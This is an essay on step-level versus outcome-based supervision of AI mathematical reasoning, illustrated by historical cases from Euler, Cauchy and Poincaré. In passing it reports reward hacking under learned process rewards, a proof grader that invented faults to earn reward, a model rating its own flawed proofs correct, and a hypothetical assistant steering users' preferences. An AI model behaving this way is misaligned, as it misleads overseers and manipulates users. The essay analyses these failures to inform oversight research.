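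### When a wrong step helps

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that it had used rewards to train. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, that earned rewards only for correct final results and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format. Its accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Without being taught how to reason, it began to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches. In one example, it wrote "Wait, wait" partway through an equation with nested square roots and went back to the beginning.

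A process reward model trained to stop at the first error handles this kind of reasoning badly. Suppose a model has to decide whether n² + n + 41 is composite (not prime) for infinitely many whole numbers n. It writes:

1. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime.
2. So the value is always prime, and the answer is no.
3. Check a larger case. For n = 40 the value is 40 × 41 + 41 = 41², so line 2 is false.
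4. The factor 41 is the reason. If n is a multiple of 41, then 41 divides n², n and 41.
5. For n = 41k the value is 41(41k² + k + 1), which is composite for every k from 1 up. The answer is yes.

The proof in lines 4 and 5 is complete, and the model found it by refuting line 2. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes marking a later step as correct if it fixes an earlier mistake or starts afresh without one. The labels would then differ as follows:

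| Line | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | *Beyond the First Error* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Positive | Correct |
| 2 | Incorrect | Negative | Incorrect |
| 3 | Incorrect | No label | Correct |
| 4 | Incorrect | No label | Correct |
| 5 | Incorrect | No label | Correct |

Better labels don't fully solve the problem, because line 2 is false under every rule. If a reward model gives it 0.05, the product of the scores for the whole solution can't exceed 0.05, however good the ending is. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states the assumption behind this, that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is, and notes that this assumption fails when a later step can correct an earlier one.

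The model could have avoided the penalty by writing "perhaps the value is always prime". One solution that OpenAI's reward model rated highly contains a failed guess of this kind. It needs a number whose square leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. It tries 3, notes that 9 does not work, and tries 5. Every line is true, because the solution never claims that 3 works. But a researcher may believe a false lemma for weeks before finding the counterexample, and a judge who sees only one line at a time can't know that the counterexample will be useful.

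Automatic labels tend to err in the opposite direction. To save human labour, researchers often have a model continue from a step many times and score the step by how often it reaches the right answer. A wrong step then scores well if the model usually corrects it later (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, 2026). Line 2 might score well because most continuations would test a larger number. The score estimates whether the solver will recover, which doesn't tell a reader who wants to rely on the step whether it is true.

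### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek tried process rewards early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given in the technical report. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning, and hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model finds ways to score well without reasoning well, and retraining the reward model to prevent this takes extra work.

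The first two reasons are specific to steps, but the third also applies to learned outcome rewards, which DeepSeek avoided for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks as well. A simple program that compares the final answer with a known one is much harder to exploit, but it works only on problems whose answers are known.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble with attempts to split reasoning at sentences, line breaks or special tags, and to score the pieces with a language model, fixed rules or measures of uncertainty. None of these attempts gave a useful training signal on either of two datasets. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference. These were small failures in particular setups, but they support DeepSeek's complaint that a "step" has no general definition.

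### Are step labels necessary in theory?

Good engineering might explain R1-Zero's success, but Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner given feedback only on outcomes does not need far more data than one given feedback on each step.

Someone with a stack of restaurant bills that list the dishes but only the total price can work out what each dish costs, as long as the orders vary enough. The theorem works in much the same way. The learner has $n$ attempts of $H$ steps each, with one total reward per attempt, and looks for the rule for rewarding single steps that best fits the totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy $\pi$, which is a way of choosing steps, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average according to the fitted rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant,

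$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate rules. The learner can then use the fitted step rewards in place of real ones.

The proof assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards and that the true rule is among the candidates. It also requires the coverage coefficient, $C$, to be reasonably small. $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the data come from coin flips, and earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps. Every option then appears in half the data, so $C$ is at most 2, while any particular sequence of 20 choices has a chance of one in 1,048,576. Surprisingly, the theorem depends on $C$ and not on how rare whole sequences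 are.

When a language model writes a solution, the situation at each step includes all the text so far, so the last situation identifies the whole sequence and $C$ can be as large as a million in this example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to a method for training language models on preferences. The theorem therefore shows that outcome labels are not inherently much worse than step labels, but it gives little assurance about long mathematical reasoning.

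The theorem also concerns only the total reward, so it doesn't give an overseer a way to tell which steps are sound. The solution with "2 days in a day" earned full marks for its outcome, and a fitted rule that gives all the credit to the last line fully accounts for that score.

Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of solving the problem leads to the same best policy as rewarding outcomes, whereas rewarding the chance itself at every step can lead to a worse one. Suppose the chance of solving the problem about n² + n + 41 is 60% at the start, still 60% after line 1, 40% after the false line 2, 90% after its refutation and 100% from line 4 on. The rewards for the changes are 0, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.4, the same total as for a solution without the detour. Step rewards can therefore leave room for backtracking from useful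 mistakes, as long as they measure progress rather than whether each line is true.

The equivalence also depends on having the data in advance. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that must collect their own data by exploring. They constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the reward if the learner sees only outcomes, but roughly with the square of that number if it receives a reward after each step. So step feedback is sometimes indispensable for learning, though nobody has shown that mathematical research resembles this problem.

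### Grading olympiad proofs

Final-answer rewards are little help when the task is to write a proof, because the statement to prove is known from the start, so someone or something has to read the reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models check such reasoning. The researchers asked three leading models of the time for step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but only 4 of 72 solutions entirely right.

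GPT-5 was the best grader, with an accuracy of 86.5% averaged over good and bad steps. If its errors were independent, it would label all nine steps of a typical solution correctly only about a quarter of the time. Yet its verdicts on whole solutions were 89.7% accurate, because a grader can put the error in the wrong place and still be right to reject the solution. GPT-5 scored only 70.6% when asked to find the first wrong step. Dedicated process reward models did much worse. One scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding first errors on an easier benchmark but only 37.3 on this one.

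Weak graders failed by approving almost everything. Pandit and colleagues found that one fairly strong open model accepted claims with too little support. One solution proved an equation for a single value and then used it as if it held for all values. Another split the problem into cases and left one out, which is hard to spot when checking one step at a time.

The models in this test are more than a year old, so current graders are probably better. The solutions were meant to look like exam scripts, with the false starts removed. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can check a finished argument and offers little evidence about how well it can check the search for one.

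DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in November 2025, this time with the whole proof as the unit. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts scored the first training proofs. Initially, the grader could earn full reward for a correct low score even if it invented the faults it listed. The researchers therefore added a second grader to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the fault lists, as judged by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before.

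They also ran the grader many times. If one reading catches a subtle flaw only 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent readings will catch it 96% of the time, which helps if a single confirmed objection is enough to reject the proof. A majority vote would lose that advantage, and Pandit and colleagues found that voting among repeated gradings by a small model barely helped. But the 64 readings come from one model, so they share its systematic errors.

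The system, trained with rewards from this grader, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked the final proofs. Shao and colleagues kept retraining the grader as the proofs improved, the extra work DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with R1.

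### Grading research proofs

By 2026 researchers were using AI graders on new mathematics. Most of these graders also give a verdict on the whole proof. The system in *QED* (2026) produced 214 candidate proofs across 18 research projects. Its verifier accepted 17 of them, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with every acceptance. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses three separate runs of GPT-5.5 to pass or fail proofs in theoretical computer science. One of its authors checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. The paper also cites another benchmark whose grader agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs.

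These results are impressive, but the samples are small. Even if one in seven accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of 17 would contain no errors about 7% of the time. Checking only accepted proofs also doesn't show how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a verifier trained on expert annotations grades proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts can supply many more labels at that level than they can for new research.

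*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports the most direct test of step-by-step grading on research mathematics. The test uses 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, and experts had already judged 11 of them valid and ten invalid. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes First Proof as ten questions from its authors' unpublished research.

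Sun's system tries to write out each deduction in a proof in more detail. It must identify which facts come from the proof, which come from outside sources and which are elementary. Every outside fact needs a citation or a proof. Before calling a step flawed, the system must identify a specific problem, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and recheck it. If it can neither complete a step nor refute it, it eventually rejects the proof.

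A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The other two presented false mathematical facts in a rigorous style, in areas where the model's knowledge was weak. The step-by-step system rejected all ten but failed to verify three of the valid proofs. One of these concerned a subgroup of a certain kind of Lie group. Specialists assume that such a group is linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, and the proof did not mention it. The general definition does not guarantee linearity, so the system did not fill in the assumption.

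Two extra catches are weak evidence for a method, and Sun ran additional tests on those two proofs. The three failures are more informative because they show that a proof can be sound for its intended readers and still lack something a careful outsider needs, which reading the steps more closely won't supply. The system sees the earlier parts of the proof, as human step labellers do. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closer to factored cognition by rewriting a proof as separate modules and checking each with limited context. On the olympiad proofs from *Hard2Verify*, it compares this method with grading single steps in isolation.

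### Where step feedback still helps

Comments on particular steps help in repairing a proof. The system in *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses a list of faults to revise its proofs, for up to 16 rounds on the hardest problems. It also grades its own work. Before the researchers rewarded it for reporting faults, it tended to rate its proofs correct even when a separate grader easily found errors. After that training, its proofs improved with each round of self-correction.

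Used this way, a verdict on a step informs the solver and need not penalise it. If a checker had pointed out the counterexample n = 40 right after line 2, the solver would have saved some time and could still have learned why 41 matters. Sun similarly argues for using step-level checks during a search to recognise dead ends early. The 21-proof test did not cover this use because all the proofs were already written.

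Better labels may also make step-level graders more reliable. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. Lean provides many more labels than experts could write, and these have a firmer basis than labels generated by another model.

Another argument for process supervision concerns safety, and it holds even if the method doesn't solve more problems. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' long-term satisfaction. It could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, training does not reward the assistant for later changes in their preferences. But they must understand the actions well enough to judge them. Uesato and colleagues note that a chip design program can train on measurements of power use and area, while feedback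 on each design decision would require detailed expert knowledge.

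## Euler's polyhedron formula, where failed proofs changed the definitions

The AI graders checked proofs whose terms already had agreed definitions, but for much of the nineteenth century mathematicians checked proofs about polyhedra without an agreed definition of "polyhedron".

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. A cube has 8 vertices (corners), 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid with a square base, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. In 1750 Leonhard Euler wrote to Christian Goldbach that V − E + F = 2 holds in general, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. *The Flaw in Euler's Proof of His Polyhedral Formula* (2007) gives his wording of the theorem, which covers "every solid enclosed by plane faces".

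Euler at first admitted that he had no strict proof. Two years later he offered one that cut off the corners one at a time, but it had gaps. Brasselet and Nguyễn's *An elementary proof of Euler's formula using Cauchy's method* (2020) credits Adrien-Marie Legendre with the first correct proof, from 1794, and states the theorem only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents, hollows or tunnels.

### Cauchy's proof

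In 1811 Augustin-Louis Cauchy presented a proof in Paris that ignores lengths and angles. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later built a dialogue around it, in which a teacher and a class of pupils argue about whether it works. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, divides the proof into three steps. For a cube they go like this:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The total is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
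2. Draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change: 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take away the ten triangles one at a time until one is left. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total, and the last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The flat network therefore had a total of 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

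Cauchy's proof looks ideal for step-by-step oversight. Lakatos's teacher describes a proof as a "decomposition of the original conjecture into subconjectures or lemmas". To accept Cauchy's proof for all polyhedra, a judge has to accept that the surface always flattens, that a diagonal always adds a face, and that the triangles always come off in one of the two ways. The pupils immediately doubt all three. Lakatos remarks in a footnote that these doubts did not occur to Cauchy or to many other excellent mathematicians of the century. As late as 1890, Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof had made the formula "absolutely indubitable" for all sorts of polyhedra.

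### A bad order of removal

The third step is wrong as it stands. A triangle in the middle of the network shares every edge with a neighbour, so taking it out removes a face but no edges. The obvious correction, working inwards from the boundary, is not enough to fix the step.

Lakatos gives an order for the cube in which the first seven removals keep V − E + F at 1 and leave three triangles. The middle triangle shares an edge with one of the others and touches the third only at a corner. Together they have 6 vertices, 8 edges and 3 faces, and 6 − 8 + 3 = 1. Removing the middle triangle next takes away two edges and a face, but the corner stays because it also belongs to the third triangle. Two separate triangles remain, and the total is now 6 − 6 + 2 = 2.

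The formula still holds for the cube, so Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, one that refutes a step of the proof but not the theorem. Removing the triangles in a different order avoids the problem, but the proof then has to show that a good order always exists, which Cauchy took to be obvious. One later author proposed choosing, whenever possible, a removal that takes away two edges and a vertex. Brasselet and Nguyễn found a network that becomes disconnected even under this rule, then repaired the proof using only ideas that Cauchy could have had. Their proof raises the vertices to different heights, as if building a pyramid over the network, and cuts the triangles at each height so that the hole can grow one level at a time.

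A judge who saw only the eighth removal in Lakatos's example could have caught the error by counting the vertices, edges and faces it removed. But Cauchy's claim was about every network, and checking removals one at a time can't establish that a good order always exists.

### Solids that break the formula

Simon Lhuilier published a more serious problem in 1813. He had noticed crystals enclosed in larger, translucent crystals in a friend's mineral collection. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has two separate surfaces, and V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Removing a face from the outer surface and flattening the rest of that surface leaves the inner one whole.

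Lhuilier also described solids with tunnels. A picture frame made of four pieces of wood with diagonal joints has four faces on each piece, and its vertices minus edges plus faces come to 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Even with one face removed, its surface can't be stretched flat, because the tunnel is still there. But if the frame is a single piece of wood, the front and back are ring-shaped faces, and the result is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Whether the shape satisfies the formula therefore depends on whether a face may have a hole in it.

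The small stellated dodecahedron, which Johannes Kepler called an "urchin", has twelve five-pointed stars as faces, which pass through one another. Its vertices minus its edges plus its faces come to 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809, two years before Cauchy's talk, that the formula fails for it. Counting the visible triangles on its spikes as the faces gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 instead. Lakatos calls this kind of reinterpretation monster-adjustment.

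| Solid | V − E + F | Where Cauchy's proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow cube | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Flattening: the surface is in two pieces |
| Picture frame with joints | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Flattening: the surface has a tunnel |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | Flattening: the stars do not join up like the surface of a ball |
| Large cube with a small cube on top | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Diagonals: a ring-shaped face surrounds the small cube |
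| Ordinary cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | Removal, if the order is bad |

The second step fails for the ring because a line from its inner boundary to its outer boundary does not divide it, so the line adds an edge but no face.

### Monsters, exceptions and hidden conditions

Among the responses to such solids that Lakatos distinguishes is monster-barring, which means insisting that the counterexample was never a polyhedron. Jonquières said this of the hollow cube in 1890, calling it a pair of distinct polyhedra. The definition then has to change, for example from a solid to a surface made of polygons. But two tetrahedra (pyramids with triangular faces) that share an edge also form such a surface, and their total is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. In 1865 August Möbius excluded them by requiring exactly two faces to meet at every edge. The picture frame meets that requirement, so Jonquières added a condition about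 planes that pass through the tunnel. Richard Baltzer in effect suggested in 1860 that a genuine polyhedron is one that satisfies the formula, which makes the theorem true by definition.

Exception-barring means accepting the counterexample and limiting the theorem to a class of solids that seems safe, such as convex ones. This limit is often too strict. An L-shaped block isn't convex, but it still satisfies the formula, since it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

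In lemma-incorporation, the mathematician finds the step that the counterexample breaks and makes it a condition of the theorem. The formula then holds for polyhedra whose faces have no holes and whose surface, after losing one face, can be stretched flat in one piece. This includes the L-shaped block but excludes the hollow cube and the picture frame. People probably wouldn't have thought of this category just by looking at solids. It comes from studying the proof, and Lakatos calls such concepts proof-generated. He never defined the term exactly, but Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, takes it to mean a definition that mathematicians need to prove a particular conjecture they value.

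### What the formula was about

Lhuilier also found a more general formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2g for a surface with g tunnels. The picture frame has one tunnel, so it should give 0. The urchin's −6 also fits, because its twelve stars join up in the same way as the faces of a solid with four tunnels.

Late in the century, Henri Poincaré extended the formula to any number of dimensions and proved that the total does not depend on how a shape is divided. Any map drawn on a sphere gives 2, as long as its regions have no holes and its lines are connected, and any similar map on a ring-shaped surface gives 0. The formula therefore describes how a surface is connected, and the flat faces and straight edges that everyone had started with are irrelevant to it.

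Poincaré's approach also uses algebra instead of a rubber surface. A simple version for the cube begins with seven edges that connect all eight vertices without forming a loop. Adding any one of the other five edges to these seven closes one loop. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose from these five loops, including choosing none, which gives the empty outline. Each choice gives a different closed outline, made up of the edges that occur in an odd number of the chosen loops.

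The faces give another way to count outlines. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose some of the six faces, and the outline of a choice consists of the edges that belong to exactly one chosen face. The chosen faces and the unchosen ones have the same outline, so there are 32 different outlines. On a cube every closed outline encloses a set of faces, which is why the two counts agree. For any surface with this property, in which two faces meet at each edge and everything is connected,

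$$2^{E-V+1} = 2^{F-1}, \quad\text{so}\quad V - E + F = 2.$$

On the picture frame, the edges form 2¹⁷ outlines, but only 2¹⁵ of these enclose a set of faces, because a loop around the opening does not enclose any.

Someone with no sense of space could check this argument from a list of which edges belong to which faces. In the later book version of *Proofs and Refutations*, a pupil called Epsilon introduces the algebraic approach by promising to "pin down the meaning of each single term". Even with precise terms, Poincaré made mistakes and had to publish a corrected proof.

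### What a judge could have checked in 1813

Suppose someone in 1813 had asked a careful judge, with no training in geometry, whether every polyhedron can be flattened after a face is removed. The answer depends on what counts as a polyhedron. It is no under Legendre's definition, which includes any solid with plane faces, because the hollow cube is a counterexample. It is also no under the definition Möbius gave in 1865, because of the picture frame. It is yes for convex solids, and yes by definition for the class that lemma-incorporation picks out. The judge could not have looked up the right definition, because mathematicians arrived at it by arguing about this proof.

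A good judge might usefully have replied that the question was too vague, but that would not have been enough. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination against debaters who switched between two meanings of a word, but Cauchy doesn't seem to have had a second meaning in mind. Lakatos thinks Cauchy could not imagine a polyhedron that was not, in effect, a deformed ball.

Much of the search could still have been done in small pieces. Someone who didn't know the proof could count the edges of a picture frame or check whether two joined tetrahedra satisfy Möbius's definition. Even the hollow cube might have come from a helper told only to find a flat-faced solid that won't flatten.

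It is harder to see how such a helper could have decided what to do next. Ruling out the hollow cube, limiting the theorem to convex solids, and looking for Lhuilier's general formula can all lead to true theorems. Choosing between them requires judging which theorem is worth having. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, doubts that anyone can give general criteria for telling a fruitful extension of a concept from a merely annoying one. Counting continuous functions as polyhedra, for example, would be silly, but it would break no rule of logic.

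### Machine-checked versions

Once the definition is fixed, a program can check every step of a proof. *Formalizing the Face Lattice of Polyhedra* (2021) lists formal proofs of the three-dimensional formula in Coq and Mizar, and of the general formula in HOL Light. All three are proof assistants, like Lean. Paulson ported the HOL Light proof to another proof assistant, Isabelle, in *Euler's Polyhedron Formula* (2026). He writes in the abstract that Lakatos's discussion leaves one "wondering whether the theorem even holds".

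It does hold, but these proofs establish different theorems. Paulson's proof covers convex solids and their equivalents in any dimension. The Mizar proof in Alama (2008), *Euler's Polyhedron Formula*, follows Poincaré and covers homology spheres, on which every loop encloses a set of faces. The L-shaped block isn't convex, so only Alama's theorem covers it. The statement check now includes choosing what "polyhedron" should mean.

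Alama later tried to add a version to Lean's library and described the attempt in slides titled *Euler's polyhedron formula*. Reviewers objected that the work was purely combinatorial and asked, "what about real polyhedra?" They also pointed out that the formalisation proved a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Lean's acceptance of the main theorem meant very little until Alama fixed this. The reviewers caught the problem by looking at what the definitions allowed, not at whether each inference was valid.

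### A theorem about series

A theorem in Cauchy's 1821 textbook has a similar history. An infinite series converges if its running totals approach a limit. Cauchy stated that if every term is a continuous function (roughly, one whose graph has no jumps) and the series converges, then the sum is continuous too. A series whose running totals are x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, is a counterexample. Each total is continuous, but their limit is 0 for every x below 1 and 1 at x = 1.

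The usual version of the proof splits the problem into parts. Let $s_n$ be the nth running total, $f$ the limit, and $r_n = f - s_n$ the part still missing after n terms. For a point $y$ close to $x$,

$$|f(y)-f(x)| \le |r_n(x)| + |r_n(y)| + |s_n(y)-s_n(x)|.$$

A judge who sees any one of the three terms on the right will agree that it can be made arbitrarily small. The last term can because $s_n$ is continuous, and the other two can because the series converges. The mistake is in combining them, since the same n has to work for every y near x. In the example, getting within 0.1 of the limit takes n = 4 at y = 0.5 and n = 230 at y = 0.99, and no n is large enough for all y below 1.

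Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, finds this a clearer example of Lakatos's method than the polyhedra. Cauchy already knew of a series, from Joseph Fourier's work on heat, that contradicts the theorem, but did not recognise it as a counterexample. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out such exceptions and restricted the theorem to a safe class of functions, but did not find the faulty step in the proof. Philipp Seidel found it in 1847. The missing condition, that the same n must work for every x, is now called uniform convergence.

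Cauchy may not have made a mistake. *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) notes that when he restated the theorem in 1853, he added the word "always" to the condition on convergence. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) explains that historians still disagree about whether he was changing the condition or clarifying it. On one reading, the series must also converge at points such as x = 1/n when n is infinitely large. The example would not meet a condition of this kind, because at x = 1 − 1/n the value of xⁿ approaches about 0.37 rather than 0 as n grows. Feferman doubts that Cauchy had a coherent theory of infinitely small quantities. If Cauchy meant the stricter condition from the start, his theorem was correct and his critics were checking a different one.

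### How typical the case is

Lakatos acknowledged that he had tidied up the history. He called the dialogue "rationally reconstructed" and put the real events in footnotes, which don't match it well. In the dialogue, counterexamples and definitions follow one another quickly. But Poinsot's objection actually came before Cauchy's proof, and mathematicians overlooked the hollow cube until Johann Hessel rediscovered it in 1832, as *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) recounts. Jonquières was still excluding counterexamples as "monsters" in 1890. These differences matter for anyone who treats the dialogue as evidence of how mathematics normally develops, but less for the question about a judge in 1813, which depends on definitions with known dates and on solids whose vertices, edges and faces anyone can count.

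Feferman's main complaint is that Lakatos generalised from too little. No particular counterexample forced mathematicians to introduce imaginary numbers or points at infinity, and they developed group theory and linear algebra to organise large amounts of existing material. Lakatos also begins with a proof that already has well-defined steps, and says almost nothing about how anyone thought of it. Some concepts are also clear from the start. Feferman argues that no criticism of a proof in the history of number theory has depended on what the positive integers are.

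Feferman also thinks that ordinary logic can describe what happened. Someone conjectures that everything with property A has property B, the proof needs a further property that A doesn't guarantee, and the corrected theorem assumes both A and that further property. This is a fair account of the finished repair, and a judge could check it in steps. But it doesn't explain how anyone finds the missing property, especially when nobody is sure what A means.

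Werndl's evidence comes from twentieth-century work on randomness in systems that follow fixed laws. Some definitions in that work are proof-generated, but others capture an idea about the natural world, such as the idea of a process that behaves like repeated throws of a die. Still others restate a useful condition in a more convenient form, or drop a requirement that follows from the rest. Werndl believes that nearly all mathematical subjects mix several of these kinds.

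Step-by-step oversight can handle some of these cases. When someone drops a redundant requirement from a definition, a judge can check a proof that the old and new versions are equivalent, just like any other step. But there is no such proof that a definition captures the right idea about randomness, or that a surface matters more than the solid inside it. Werndl found that mathematicians seldom write down their reasons for such choices, and that assessing those reasons takes detailed knowledge of the subject.

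## Poincaré's prize memoir, where an editor's questions overturned a theorem

Henri Poincaré won an international prize for a paper whose main conclusion about stability was false. The three judges, who included two of Europe's leading mathematicians, did not notice the error. Poincaré found it himself while answering questions from the editor who was preparing the paper for print. In correcting it, he gave the first mathematical description of what scientists now call chaos.

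### King Oscar's prize

The three-body problem is to work out how three bodies, such as the Sun, Jupiter and an asteroid, move under one another's gravity. Two bodies that stay together follow ellipses around their common centre of mass. Nobody had a general solution for three bodies, and nobody knew whether the solar system was stable or might one day throw out a planet.

In 1885 the Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler announced a competition in his journal, *Acta Mathematica*, to mark the 60th birthday of King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway. The prize was a gold medal and 2,500 crowns, more than a third of Mittag-Leffler's annual salary. He judged the entries with Karl Weierstrass in Berlin and Charles Hermite in Paris. One of the four set problems was to find series that would give the positions of any number of bodies at any time. In May 1888 Poincaré submitted a paper that introduced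 a new geometrical way of studying this problem, though it didn't solve it.

The judges agreed that Poincaré should win, but they had trouble following the paper. Barrow-Green (1993), in *Poincare and the Three Body Problem*, quotes Hermite's complaint that when a colleague asked Poincaré to explain important points, he would only reply "it is so, it is like that". Dugac (1985), in *La influencia cientifica de Henri Poincare*, quotes a November 1888 letter in which Mittag-Leffler told Poincaré that he and Weierstrass had spent a month studying nothing but the paper and still didn't understand the proof of one proposition. Poincaré responded to requests for explanation with notes that eventually ran to 93 pages. The King approved the award on 20 January 1889, before either the judges or Poincaré had found the mistake.

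### What Poincaré claimed

Poincaré concentrated on a simplified case in which two heavy bodies circle each other and a third, too light to affect them, moves in the same plane. The mass of the smaller heavy body is a small fraction μ of the larger one's, about 0.001 for Jupiter and the Sun.

Poincaré looked at the light body's position and velocity once per circuit instead of following it continuously. Each observation is a point on a surface, and the laws of motion give a rule, or map, that takes each point to the next. An orbit that repeats exactly after one circuit returns to the same point, so the map leaves that point fixed.

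Some repeating orbits are unstable, and two special curves pass through the fixed point of such an orbit. Points on the incoming curve get closer to the fixed point with every circuit. Points on the outgoing curve started arbitrarily close to the fixed point and are moving away.

Yoccoz, in *Une erreur féconde du mathématicien Henri Poincaré*, compares this to a pendulum made from a rigid rod. The rod is unstable when balanced upright. If it leaves that position infinitely slowly, it swings all the way round and approaches the top again without ever reaching it. The same motion leaves the upright position and returns towards it, so the outgoing and incoming curves are the same.

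Poincaré believed that the curves also joined up for his light body. They would then form a closed surface in the full space of possible positions and velocities, and no orbit could cross it. He thought he had therefore proved stability, in the sense that a light body that started inside the surface would stay inside forever.

### Phragmén's questions

Edvard Phragmén, who was in his mid-twenties and had studied under Mittag-Leffler, had read all the entries for the judges and was now editing the winning paper. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, quotes him as writing in December 1888 that he would not have hesitated to say there was a great mistake if the author had been anyone else.

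On 16 July 1889 Mittag-Leffler told Poincaré that Phragmén found some passages a little obscure. Rågstedt explains in *From Order to Chaos* that Phragmén wanted to know how anyone could be sure that the infinite series Poincaré used to describe the two curves converged. Poincaré sent two more explanatory notes, but they did not satisfy Phragmén. According to Mittag-Leffler's recollections twenty years later, Phragmén wrote to Poincaré twice more that autumn.

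On 30 November Poincaré telegraphed Mittag-Leffler to stop the printing. In a letter postmarked the next day, he explained that that morning he had told Phragmén about an error, which now looked more serious. The surface that was supposed to confine the light body was not closed, and he wondered whether the remaining results still deserved the prize.

By then Mittag-Leffler had sent printed copies to Hermite, Weierstrass and several other mathematicians and astronomers. He recovered almost all of them and destroyed the edition. Poincaré agreed to pay for the wasted printing, which cost just over 3,500 crowns, about 1,000 more than he had won. Mittag-Leffler let Weierstrass believe that minor corrections had caused the delay, until rumours of serious errors reached Berlin in February 1890.

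Poincaré sent a revised version on 5 January 1890, five weeks after the telegram, and it appeared in print at the end of the year. The paper grew from about 160 pages, or 250 with the notes, to 270. At Mittag-Leffler's request, Poincaré did not say in print what the error had been. Barrow-Green could reconstruct the error because a copy of the first printing survives with Poincaré's corrections.

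### Two false claims

Brent credits Phragmén with finding the error, but Barrow-Green and Yoccoz say Poincaré found it in a different part of the paper. Barrow-Green traces it to a corollary about curves that almost close.

The argument for the corollary relies on the map preserving area, suitably measured. In a simplified version, suppose the outgoing curve comes back slightly inside the incoming one. A short line across the gap then encloses a region with the two curves. The map moves the line further along the gap, and the new region is the old one minus a sliver, so its area has shrunk, which is impossible. If the outgoing curve came back outside the incoming one, the area would grow, which is impossible too. The two curves must therefore meet.

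Poincaré concluded that they were the same curve. That would have been right for the pendulum, because its position and velocity move continuously along a single path, and two such paths can't meet without being identical. But the stroboscopic map jumps from point to point, and each of Poincaré's curves contains points from many different orbits, so two such curves can cross at one point and then separate.

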